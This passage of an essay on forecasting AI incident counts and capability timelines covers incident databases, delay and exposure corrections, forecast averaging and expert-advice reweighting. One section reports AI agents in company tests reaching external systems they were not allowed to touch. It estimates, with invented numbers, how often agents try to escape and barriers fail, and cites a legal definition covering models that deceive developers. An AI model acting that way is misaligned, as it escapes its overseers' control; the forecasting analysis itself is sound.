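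The median 2025 forecast was 60 incidents too low. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Part of the error comes from the data, because the team started from 215 incidents for 2024 instead of 233, perhaps because they used only incidents that already had a risk label. Scaling their forecast up in proportion gives 327, which is 35 too low. A plain exponential would have been closer. Booth (2026) reports growth of 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and another 50% on top of 233 gives 350, which is 12 too low.

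This result also depends on the date of the count. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database continues to revise its totals for past years. At least 37 of the 148 entries that Atherton lists for May to July 2026 are for events in 2025. If Stanford HAI counted before May, the 2025 total had reached at least 399 by the end of July. Against that total, the exponential is 49 too low and the team's original median is 97 too low, and each 2025 incident added later will increase both errors.

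The team also forecast how the total would divide among types of risk. They forecast that malicious use would fall from 83 incidents in 2024 to 76 in 2025, lowering its share from 39% to 25%. The actual share probably rose, since MIT finds that fraud and intentional harm each had a larger share in 2025 than in 2024. The model had blended recent shares with older ones and with an equal split between types. Blending helps when a recent change is noise, but here it seems to have made the forecast miss a real trend.

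Its median forecast for 2030 is 1,902 incidents, or more than five a day. From May to July 2026, the AI Incident Database's editors added about 1.6 entries a day. Unless they get much more help, the count could flatten while harm kept growing. An exponential curve can't reproduce that flattening, whether or not it comes from a Poisson regression.

### Projections from the OECD monitor

Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, used the OECD monitor's much larger numbers and a different method. They applied exponential smoothing to monthly totals of incidents and hazards from January 2018 to October 2024. The totals had grown from about 20 a month in 2018 to more than 500 by late 2023, with a peak of 844 in early 2024. They drew three paths to 2030:

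- more than 2,500 a month if AI adoption goes unchecked;
- about 1,000 a month if regulation slows the growth;
- a decline after 2025, possibly to below the level at the time, under strong regulation.

These are scenarios, and it would be a mistake to score them as one forecast. Exponential smoothing only continues the level and trend of past data, so the effect of regulation has to come from the researchers' assumptions. The researchers attach no probabilities to the three paths, which together allow for almost any outcome.

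It's also hard to tell which path incident counts are following. Stanford HAI reports that the OECD monitor's monthly incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. These figures exclude hazards, so they aren't directly comparable with the 844, which includes them. Hazards make up about 37% of everything in the monitor. If that share also held in recent months, including hazards would raise the peak to about 690 and the average to about 520. That would be close to the level of late 2023 and well below the steepest path, although the calculation is rough and the OECD may have changed how it sorts articles.

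The two sets of projections also have different growth rates. The worst case for one database, a rise from 500 a month in late 2023 to 2,500 in 2030, requires growth of a little under 30% a year. The hackathon team's median for the AI Incident Database grows faster, by about 45% a year, so a growth rate from one database can't be applied to the other.

### Correcting for delay and exposure

Abraham and colleagues propose correcting the counts before extending them, using methods from disease surveillance. They first correct for late reports. They measure the delay between each event and its reports, and fit a curve for the share of reports that arrive within a given time. They then divide the current count by the share that should have arrived by now. Their curve for self-driving cars implies that about 59% of reports appear within 30 days and 74% within 90. A month with 10 reports 30 days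 later would therefore be corrected to about 17.

This covers the delay between an event and a report of it, but an editor may take much longer to find the report. Abraham and colleagues put the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 at one day, but the entries editors added between May and July 2026 include deepfake cases from May 2025. For future work, the hackathon team suggested a better approach, comparing the database's weekly snapshots since March 2021 to see how much each month's total grew afterwards. That would capture both delays, though it would still miss a sudden search through old news, like the one in Kosovo.

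Exposure enters a Poisson regression as an extra term:

ln λ = ln E + a + b × year,

where E is the amount of use. The slope *b* now measures the change in incidents per unit of use. California makes companies that test self-driving cars report their mileage, so for these cars E is known. Between December 2020 and November 2024, Abraham and colleagues counted 39 incidents and 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The raw count was flat and the rate per mile fell slightly. They conclude that growing use accounts for the incidents, but the fall could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

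Forecasting the count this way requires a forecast of E, which can be as hard to make as a forecast of a capability trend. The equation also assumes that twice the mileage brings twice the incidents. According to company posts that Mengesha and colleagues cite, the total distance driven by Waymo's robotaxis rose from 100 million miles in July 2025 to 200 million in February 2026. At 1.67 incidents per million miles, the additional 100 million miles would have produced about 167 incidents in seven months. At that pace, robotaxis would have accounted for about two thirds of the 108 entries that the database gained between November and January, a total Atherton reports in an earlier roundup. But only 18 of the 148 entries in the database's later batch involved physical systems of any kind, including delivery robots and a naval vessel. The old rate doesn't fit these later entries, perhaps because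 it divided incidents from several places by test miles in California alone, or because a minor robotaxi crash is no longer news. A forecaster with enough data could estimate how strongly incidents rise with mileage instead of assuming that they rise in proportion.

California also provides a check on the database, because companies testing self-driving cars there must report every collision. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly collision reports with the database's monthly count of self-driving incidents from 2019 to early 2025 and found a correlation of only 0.12. Allowing for a delay raised it to 0.20 at most. After Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost nothing, while press coverage pushed the database's count up. Small numbers explain some of the mismatch, since the database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month. The result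 shows that a good forecast of the database's count could be a poor forecast of harm, though it doesn't show that the count is unpredictable.

Exposure is much harder to measure for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attempts go unreported. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues could reach no conclusion about trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Abraham and colleagues estimate exposure to deepfakes from the stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub gave to eight popular programs. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure programmers' interest better than they measure the number of fakes. Corrections for exposure therefore work best for incidents involving things like cars, a small part of the database, and worst for fraud, which makes up a growing part.

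### Events without a history

A count model needs past events, and some events in 2026 had hardly any precedent. During tests at AI companies, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) accessed external computer systems that they weren't supposed to touch. A forecaster who counted such cases separately at the end of 2025 would have had all zeros or almost all zeros. A Poisson regression fitted only to zeros forecasts zero for every future period, and so does the last-value method.

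Years with no events limit how common an event is likely to be. If the rate is λ a year, the chance of three years with no event is e^(−3λ). This falls to 5% when λ is about 1, so three such years are reasonable evidence against a rate much above one a year. But the calculation assumes that the rate stayed constant. At the start of those three years, few agents could break into anything, so we can infer very little from them about the next year.

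Another basis is to break the event into steps and estimate each one. The numbers here are invented. If companies run 20,000 tests a year with capable agents, one run in 1,000 tries to get out, the barriers fail one time in ten, and companies disclose half of the cases, the expected count is

20,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1 a year.

Companies' own logs could supply the first two numbers, and deliberate attempts to break the barriers could supply the third. The fourth is mostly a matter of judgement. If each number could be off by a factor of three and the errors are independent, the product could be off by a factor of about nine, which gives a range from roughly one case in nine years to nine cases a year. Even an estimate this uncertain is more useful than a forecast of zero, because it changes with the number of tests and the strength of the barriers.

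Records of near misses would narrow the range, since an agent that tries to get past the barrier and fails gives us evidence about the second and third steps. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, and that no widely used system does this for AI. Legal definitions also differ on whether near misses count. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has happened, while California's also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody gets hurt.

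The first cases also change how people report later ones. Companies search their old logs, journalists know what to ask, and editors must decide whether a break-in by many copies of one agent is one incident or many. Any of these could cause a jump in the count in the second year. A forecaster can use the early cases to correct the estimates in the chain, such as how often barriers fail, but three or four cases are too few to fit a trend line.

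## Averaging several forecasts

For most AI series, several methods look reasonable and the record is too short to show which is best. A forecaster can average the methods' forecasts instead of choosing one. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review more than fifty years of research on the practice and conclude that combined forecasts are, on average, substantially better than the separate ones.

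### Why averaging helps

Suppose two methods forecast the same quantity, and neither is too high or too low on average. Their errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and a covariance *c*, which is the correlation between the errors multiplied by σ₁σ₂. If the first forecast gets the weight *w* and the second gets 1 − *w*, the error variance of the combined forecast is

V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)c.

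This is smallest at

w* = (σ₂² − c) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c).

If the errors of two time horizon forecasts have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 doublings and a correlation of 0.5, their covariance *c* is 0.6. The best weight on the first forecast is then 0.84/1.24, or about 0.68.

| Forecast | Weight on the first method | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Second method alone | 0 | 1.44 |
| First method alone | 1 | 1.00 |
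| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Best weights | 0.68 | 0.87 |

Averaging the two methods' forecasts is more accurate than using the better method alone, because when one forecast is too high, the other is sometimes too low, and their errors partly cancel.

The squared error of an equal-weight average is also never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, even when those forecasts are biased. It equals that average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts around their mean. If two people forecast benchmark scores of 40% and 60% and the result is 48%, their squared errors are 64 and 144, which average 104. Both forecasts are 10 points from their mean of 50%, so their variance is 100 and the squared error of the mean is 4. An equal-weight average can still do worse than the best individual forecast.

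### The forecast combination puzzle

Forecasters don't know the variances and the correlation in advance, so they estimate the best weights from past errors. Very often the estimated weights do no better than equal ones, although one would expect them to. Stock and Watson, who studied forecasts of economic growth in seven developed countries, named this the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern in several of the M competitions, including M4, where an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series. They also cite a comparison on many series from different sources, in which the best way of combining forecasts differed between sources but simple averages gave the largest gains overall.

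The most common explanation is that estimating the weights costs more than the ideal weights are worth. The formula for the variance can also be written as

V(w) = V(w*) + (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c)(w − w*)².

In the example, using 0.5 instead of 0.68 adds only 0.04 to the variance, which is the most a forecaster can gain by finding the ideal weights. If the forecaster estimates the weight from *n* independent outcomes and the forecast errors are normally distributed, random error in the estimate adds V(w*)/(n − 2) to the variance on average.

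| Past outcomes | Expected error variance with estimated weights |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.88 |

It takes about 25 outcomes to estimate weights that perform as well as equal weights. METR's record is long enough for only about six separate one-year forecasts, and weights estimated from six outcomes would do worse than the better method alone.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) offers a different explanation, that the usual tests can rarely detect an advantage for better weights. In one simulation the best weight was 0.25, well away from equal weights, yet with fewer than 1,000 observations, half of them used for fitting, the test detected the advantage less than half the time. Forecasters normally fit each method first and choose the weights afterwards, and noise from the first step hides the effect of the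 weights. When Frazier and colleagues fitted everything in one step to daily returns on the S&P 500, the puzzle disappeared. One-step fitting isn't possible when the pool includes expert judgement or a foundation model somebody else has trained. Low power explains ties between weighting schemes better than it explains repeated wins for equal weights, which estimation error explains more naturally.

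Part of the puzzle may come from how researchers choose their examples. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) points out that researchers often discard poor methods before comparing ways to combine the rest. The remaining methods are then about equally good, which favours equal weights. People may also be less inclined to report cases where the simple average did badly. The paper also notes that sudden changes in the data make weights estimated from old errors misleading, which is a concern for a series like the Epoch index, whose pace changed in 2024.

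The evidence therefore supports equal weights for a small pool that somebody has chosen carefully. A forecaster who wants to use past accuracy can weight each method by the inverse of its average squared error and ignore the correlations, which are hard to estimate. In the example this gives weights of 0.59 and 0.41 and a variance of 0.88, if the two error variances are known. Wang and colleagues report that such weights have done better than those that try to account for correlations. (Weights can also change as each new outcome arrives.)

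### When an average doesn't help

If every forecast in the pool is too low, any average of them is too low as well. The four earlier forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6, from the last value and METR's three growth rates, come to about 434 minutes when averaged in doublings. METR measured 431 minutes on its private tasks. Two of the forecasts were below that figure and two were above it, so their errors nearly cancelled. On all the tasks, METR measured 719 minutes. All four forecasts were below that, and their average is too low by 0.73 doublings, which equals the average of the four separate misses.

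AI forecasts have often erred in the same direction. Both trend lines through the FrontierMath scores were too low, so averaging them would have given about 70% when the result was 97.6%. Groups of human forecasters have the same problem. *Forecasting*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes superforecasters who expected the best score on one benchmark to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, when it reached 68%. Adding more forecasters with the same view of AI progress wouldn't have helped.

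Methods that share data or assumptions tend to miss in the same direction. If *N* methods are equally accurate, each with error variance σ², and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

If the correlation between the methods' errors is 0.5, averaging two methods lowers the variance by 25%, averaging ten lowers it by 45%, and adding more can never lower it by more than 50%. If the correlation is 0.9, averaging ten methods lowers it by only 9%. Three exponentials fitted to the same METR record from different starting dates probably have a correlation closer to 0.9 than to 0.5.

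Near-duplicate forecasts also distort the weights. If a pool contains three exponentials and one S-curve, equal weights put 75% on exponential growth because the forecaster thought of more versions of it. The forecaster can average the three exponentials, then average the result with the S-curve, which gives each type of curve half the weight. Wang and colleagues describe a related approach that groups forecasts by past performance.

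A poor method can make the average worse than the best method alone. With two unbiased methods, equal weights and an error correlation of 0.5, this happens when the worse method's errors have a standard deviation more than 1.3 times the better method's. If the correlation in the first example were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the average would have an error variance of 1.15, compared with 1.00 for the better method.

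Qian and colleagues give a more extreme case. One method uses the factor that drives the outcome, and the other always predicts the historical average. If the factor causes four times as much variance as random noise does, the simple average of the two forecasts has twice the squared error of the first method, however much data there is. They call this combining for adaptation, because the forecaster can at best match the best method. In combining for improvement, each method has something the others lack, and a good combination can beat them all. A forecaster usually doesn't know which situation applies.

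Wang and colleagues describe a screening procedure that first removes any method that does worse than a simple benchmark, then avoids combining pairs whose errors are highly correlated. For AI series, the benchmark could be the last-value method. A short backtest is usually enough for the first step. Correlations estimated from a few outcomes are unreliable, so for the second step it is safer to look at which data and assumptions the methods share.

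### Means, medians and units

The median ignores how far away an extreme forecast is, which makes it safer than the mean when one method might go badly wrong. Suppose three methods forecast time horizons of 200, 400 and 1,600 minutes. The mean is 733 minutes and the median is 400. If a mistake turns the 1,600 into 160,000, the mean rises to over 53,000 minutes, but the median stays at 400. But the median also ignores real information about how far apart the forecasts are. Study results differ on which is more accurate. Wang and colleagues cite one study that found no significant difference, one that favoured the mean and two that favoured the median. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest, is a compromise for larger pools.

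The mean also depends on the unit used. Forecasts of 200 and 1,600 minutes average 900 minutes, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 566. The forecasts are three doublings apart, and 566 is one and a half doublings from each, while 900 is, in doublings, much closer to the higher one. A forecaster who measures errors in doublings should therefore average the logarithms.

For benchmark scores near a limit, the corresponding scale is log-odds. Forecasts of 50% and 98% have a plain average of 74%. Their odds are 1 and 49, which average to 7 on the log scale, equivalent to a score of 87.5%. Neither average is correct in general, so the forecaster should choose the scale along with the loss, before seeing the forecasts. With an odd number of forecasts, the median is the same on all of these scales.

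### Averaging whole distributions

A single average doesn't show how much the forecasts disagree. Forecasts of 200 and 1,600 minutes have a geometric mean of 566 minutes, the same as two forecasts of 566. Suppose one method predicts a plateau around 200 minutes and another predicts growth to around 1,600, and each gives a normal distribution on a log scale with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. There are two common ways to combine these distributions.

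A mixture, or linear pool, averages the probabilities that the methods give to each outcome. Its variance is the average variance of the methods plus the variance of their central forecasts:

0.5² + 1.5² = 2.5,

so its standard deviation is about 1.6 doublings. The mixture has one peak near 200 minutes and another near 1,600.

Quantile averaging instead averages the methods' forecasts at each percentile, such as the 5th, the median and the 95th. The result has a single peak at 566 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, so it is as narrow as either original forecast.

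| Way of combining | 90% interval | Probability of 320 to 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | about 130 to 2,500 minutes | 9% |
| Quantile averaging | about 320 to 1,000 minutes | 90% |

Quantile averaging is clearly wrong here, because its interval excludes both methods' central forecasts. The mixture keeps a plateau and continued growth as separate possibilities. Someone who needs a single number can still report 566, which minimises the mixture's expected squared error, measured in doublings, but should add that an outcome near 566 is unlikely.

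There is a good case for quantile averaging when the methods are noisy estimates of the same thing. Wang and colleagues report that theoretical and empirical comparisons generally favour it, since a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts tends to be too wide. But if the individual forecasts are too narrow, the extra width of a mixture can correct them. That may apply to many AI forecasts, whose ranges assume the current trend will continue. The choice hardly matters when the methods nearly agree. If their central forecasts were only 0.2 doublings apart, the mixture would have a standard deviation of 0.51 instead of 0.5.

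The textbook chapter recommends a mixture, but its example is closer to quantile averaging. One method gives 3 to 4 years between major breakthroughs and another gives 1.5 to 2, and the chapter combines them into 2 to 3 years with a wider interval. A mixture would put most of its probability on the two original ranges and little on the gap between them.

A mixture also needs weights. Bayesian model averaging starts with a probability for each model and multiplies it by how well the model predicted the data. In *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, Steel (2019) argues that this is better than choosing one model, which ignores the evidence for the others and makes forecasts overconfident. But he warns that the weights are typically quite sensitive to prior assumptions, even in large samples. Several curves fit METR's record about equally well, so someone who starts with an 80% probability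 of growth and 20% of a plateau would finish with much the same weights. The calculation therefore doesn't make the forecaster's judgement any more objective.

### How AI forecasters combine evidence

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, now uses a mixture of this type. One of its main forecasting targets is the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward two members' median forecasts by more than a year, partly because of new time-horizon data. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that relying on time horizons had serious weaknesses. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite value would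 be enough.

They therefore added two other methods. One uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. The other extends the relation between capability and the leading AI company's revenue, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch index.

A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The Automated Coder would therefore arrive in May 2028. This date depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift today, and starting there would delay the date to spring 2030.

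The AI Futures Project runs the three methods separately and combines their forecasts in a weighted mixture. Each author sets the weights by judgement and gives the most weight to uplift. They then adjust the result for things the model leaves out. For example, Halstead lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60% because the model's forecast seemed too confident.

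All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the methods aren't independent. Each estimates how much effective computing power an Automated Coder would need, and the same model then predicts when companies will reach that level. If that model is wrong about the growth of computing power, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. The same people also chose the inputs for every method. They say they tried not to look at the results while doing so, except that Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's results before choosing his uplift figures.

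Suppose each method's date has an error with a standard deviation of 12 months. Averaging three independent methods would reduce this to about 7 months, but with a correlation of 0.8 it would fall only to about 11. (These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the correlation.)

Kokotajlo's fourth source of evidence is the pace of real progress compared with *AI 2027*, the group's detailed scenario. The estimate of that pace depends on how it is averaged. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts it at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace when averaged by category of prediction. Over individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. An event that the scenario placed two years after its start would take 41 months at 58% and 29 months at 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category figures, and later data raised their overall estimate to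 about 75%.

In November the group changed its forecasts substantially, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest in the group, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. A superhuman AI researcher is a different milestone from the Automated Coder, and the new forecast may be wrong. Even so, the revision suggests that the methods' agreement in August was a poor guide to how much new evidence could change the forecast.

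Nobody has yet scored this mixture against its three parts, and nobody can do so on its main target until an Automated Coder arrives. Sarma and colleagues find that influential models of AI progress lack independent validation, and they recommend comparing several imperfect signals instead of relying on one. This advice is sensible, but it hasn't been tested directly on long-range AI forecasts. The closest scored example is the median forecast in the persuasion tournament, which pooled people instead of methods and didn't clearly beat a trend rule.

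The group could get a result much sooner by using every method to forecast the same near-term quantity, such as the best score on the Epoch index in six months. It would have to publish the separate forecasts alongside the combined one, so that anyone could score them all once the actual value was known.

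## Reweighting methods as outcomes arrive

An equal-weight average gives inaccurate methods as much influence as accurate ones. A forecaster can instead start with equal weights and change them after each outcome. Computer scientists call this prediction with expert advice, where an "expert" can be any forecasting method in the pool, human or mechanical. Their main results put an upper bound on regret, which is the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best method in the pool. The bounds hold for any sequence of outcomes, so unlike the guarantees for choosing a rule from past data, they don't require the future to resemble the past.

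### How the weights change

The standard procedure has five steps.

1. Give each of the N methods the same weight.
2. Collect the methods' forecasts and publish their weighted average.
3. Observe the outcome and calculate each method's loss.
4. Multiply each weight by e^(−η × loss), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Go back to step 2.

The number η is the learning rate. The weights stay equal if η is zero, and almost all the weight goes to the method with the lowest total loss so far if η is very high.

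Suppose three methods forecast the best score on a benchmark in each of two rounds. The loss is the absolute error in points divided by 100, and η is 2. The scores are invented.

| | Last value | S-curve | Expert survey | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in round 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| Forecast | 50% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Loss when the outcome is 80% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
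| Weight in round 2 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.40 | |
| Forecast | 80% | 86% | 95% | 88% |
| Loss when the outcome is 84% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Weight in round 3 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.36 | |

The survey did best in round 1, so its high forecast got more weight in round 2 and made the average slightly worse (equal weights would have given 87%). Over both rounds, the weighted average had a loss of 0.24 and the survey, the best single method, had a loss of 0.21, so the regret is 0.03.

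Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* explains why copying whichever method is ahead can go badly wrong. Suppose one method always says yes, another always says no, and the outcomes go against the current leader every time. Someone who copies the leader is wrong in every round, although one of the two methods must be right at least half the time. Any rule that must answer yes or no can fail this way, because the outcomes could always be the opposite of its answers. A forecaster who can state a probability can avoid this by giving one near 50% while the two methods are level.

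### How large the regret can be

The basic guarantee applies to any loss that lies between 0 and 1 and is convex, which means that the loss of an averaged forecast is never more than the average of the separate losses. Absolute and squared error both qualify if forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1. With N methods and T rounds,

regret ≤ √( (T/2) ln N ).

The proof follows the total weight when nobody rescales it. The total starts at 1. After T rounds it is at least as large as the best method's share, (1/N) e^(−ηB), where B is the best method's total loss. It also can't be too large. By a standard inequality (Hoeffding's), each round multiplies the total by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the loss of the weighted average in that round. If M is the weighted average's total loss, the final total is therefore at most e^(−ηM + η²T/8). Combining the two limits gives

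M − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals the guarantee. *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* (Shalizi, Klinkner and colleagues, 2011) starts from a more general version of the same inequality, which allows unequal starting weights.

With five methods, the weighted average's error is guaranteed to exceed the best method's by no more than 0.34 a round on average after 7 rounds, and 0.034 after 700. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.34 is large. If the best method misses benchmark scores by 10 points on average over 7 rounds, the weighted average could miss by 44. Adding methods has a fairly small effect by comparison, since going from 5 to 50 raises the limit by only 56%.

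A better rule wouldn't help much in the worst case. Gokcesu and Kozat (2022), in *Optimal Tracking in Prediction with Expert Advice*, prove a lower limit on the regret that any rule can guarantee. For five methods and seven rounds, the limit is about 0.19 per round. They also give a version of the rule that, unlike the formula for η, doesn't require the forecaster to know the number of rounds or the largest possible loss in advance.

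These are worst cases, and the actual regret is often far smaller. In the two-round example, the formula gives a maximum regret of 1.05, but the actual regret was 0.03.

### A stronger result for probabilities

Probability forecasts have a much better guarantee under log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An 80% forecast has a loss of 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't.

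When η is 1, e^(−loss) is the probability the method gave to the outcome, so step 4 multiplies each weight by that probability. As Sterkenburg points out, this is Bayes's rule, and the procedure becomes the Bayesian model averaging that economists use.

Suppose three methods give a first event probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30%, which average 60%. The event happens, and the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The methods then give a second event probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20%, and the weighted average is again 60%. This event doesn't happen. The averaged forecasts gave the two outcomes together a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The three methods gave them 0.18, 0.30 and 0.24, and the plain average of those is also 0.24.

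That always works. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence of outcomes is the average of the N methods' probabilities for it:

P_mix = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N)/N ≥ P_best/N.

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of the best method + ln N.

The mixture can therefore never trail the best of five methods by more than ln 5, or 1.61, over any number of rounds. That is 0.23 a round after 7 rounds and 0.0023 after 700. (Log loss has a trap, though. A method that gives zero probability to something that then happens gets a weight of zero and never recovers.)

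Squared error, which is the Brier score on yes-or-no questions, has a similar limit. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (Robinson and Herbster, 2021) gives it as half of ln N in total, provided the forecaster combines the forecasts with a slightly different formula from the weighted average. For five methods the total is 0.80, which is 0.11 per question after 7 questions and 0.02 after 40. Absolute error has no such limit, so the choice of loss affects how soon the guarantee becomes useful.

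### When the best method changes

All these results compare the forecaster with a single method used throughout. The pace of the Epoch index changed in early 2024, and the best way of extending it may have changed too. Plain reweighting can be slow to adjust to such a change. If a method's weight has fallen to a millionth of the top method's, and it then starts giving each outcome that occurs twice the probability the top method gives, the two weights take about 20 rounds to become equal.

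The usual remedy, Fixed Share, takes a small fraction α of each method's weight after every update and divides the total equally among all the methods. With five methods and α at 5%, no weight can fall below 1%. A method that starts from 1% and improves by the same amount as before overtakes the leader in about 6 rounds.

The forecaster can now compete with a sequence of methods, such as a slow exponential until 2024 and a fast one afterwards. For log loss, Robinson and Herbster give the limit on regret against the best sequence with *k* changes as

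(k + 1) ln N + (T − 1) H(k/(T − 1)), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The first term accounts for not knowing which k + 1 methods to use, and the second for not knowing when to change. The limits below are for five methods and 41 rounds (ten years of quarterly outcomes).

| Changes allowed | Limit on total regret | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 0.31 |
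| 3 | 17.1 | 0.42 |

Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question loses 0.69 per round, so a limit of 0.42 is a weak guarantee. Going by the guarantees alone, allowing for one change is worthwhile only if it lowers the total loss by more than 6.3. The forecaster also has to guess the number of changes, k, beforehand, because the best α is k/(T − 1).

Lu and Zhang (2019), in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert*, explain that for losses between 0 and 1, the limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of stretches between changes. Nobody can improve on this limit in general, but they prove smaller ones for cases where the best sequence has small losses or where every method's loss drifts slowly. Robinson and Herbster lower the limit for cases where the best sequence returns to a method that did well before. The reduction is large when the pool is huge (their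 illustration has 500,000 methods) and fairly small when it has five.

Shalizi and colleagues address a different problem, that the right method may not exist yet when forecasting starts. They add a new method to the pool at regular intervals and fit it only to recent data, so the oldest method uses the whole record and the newest uses only the latest stretch. This approach suits the dispute over METR's growth rates, because a forecaster could keep adding exponentials with later starting dates and reweight them as outcomes arrive.

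They tested it on 252 quarters of American economic growth, adding a new model every four years and allowing for 15 changes, and judged that the weighted forecast did quite well. But if losses lie between 0 and 1, their formula guarantees only that regret averages no more than about 0.44 per quarter, even after 63 years of data, so the guarantee explains very little of the good result on growth.

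### Is this the one method for everything?

A rule for changing the weights on a pool of methods counts as a single forecasting method if forecasters write it down in advance. It usually does slightly worse than the pool's best method for a given series, but it comes close to the best on every series, which no fixed method in the pool can generally do.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz calls reweighting methods by their past success meta-induction, and he thinks it goes a long way towards solving David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that we can't justify learning from past experience by saying that it has worked so far, because that is itself an appeal to past experience. As Sterkenburg reconstructs it, Schurz's argument has two steps. The first is a mathematical proof that meta-induction does nearly as well as any method it has access to, whatever the world is like. The second is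 the observation that scientific methods have done best so far. It follows that meta-induction now favours science, and the argument doesn't assume that nature is uniform.

*Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (Schurz, 2023) argues that meta-induction's advantage over worse methods is compatible with the theorem that all methods have the same average error over all possible worlds. In the long run, the worlds where meta-induction beats worse methods have a total probability of zero under the uniform distribution, so they don't affect the average. But these worlds are uncountably many, and they are the only ones where intelligent prediction can succeed. In the short run, meta-induction has a small regret, but it does well in regular worlds and avoids very large losses in irregular ones.

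In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) agrees that the results are compatible but doesn't agree that they give a reason to prefer meta-induction. His theorems compare each method's average over all worlds, while regret compares two methods within the same world. Suppose method A loses 1 more than method B in nine of ten equally likely worlds, and B loses 9 more than A in the tenth. Their average losses are equal, but A never trails B by more than 1, while B can trail A by 9. Anyone who wants the lowest expected loss should be indifferent between them. Wolpert says that the usual form of Bayesian decision theory gives no weight to this kind of advantage.

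That seems right about expected loss, but many forecasters have a reason to care about regret. An agency that has to defend its choice of method afterwards will find it easier to accept being slightly behind nine times than far behind once, though this preference isn't evidence about the world.

Wolpert also constructs cases where choosing the method with the worst past record beats random guessing, while choosing the one with the best record does worse. Schurz replies that meta-induction can add this contrary rule to its pool and will then do nearly as well as that rule. This works against any particular rival, but a new contrary rule can be constructed for the enlarged mixture. That rule isn't in the pool, so the same objection can be raised again.

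They also disagree about the uniform distribution. Wolpert points out that one version of his theorems averages over all possible distributions instead of assuming one. Schurz answers that averaging evenly over distributions is just a uniform assumption one level up. For a yes-or-no event, if every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the expected probability is again 1/2. Schurz has the stronger argument here, but he still has to show that the methods in his pool are any good, and Sterkenburg criticizes him on this point.

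Sterkenburg accepts much of the argument but thinks it establishes less than Schurz wants. Even when science has the largest weight, many rivals with small weights can together outweigh it, so the argument supports following science only if science has been ahead by a very wide margin. Even then, it supports following science only for now, since the weights could shift later. The result also depends on having the right pool of methods, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

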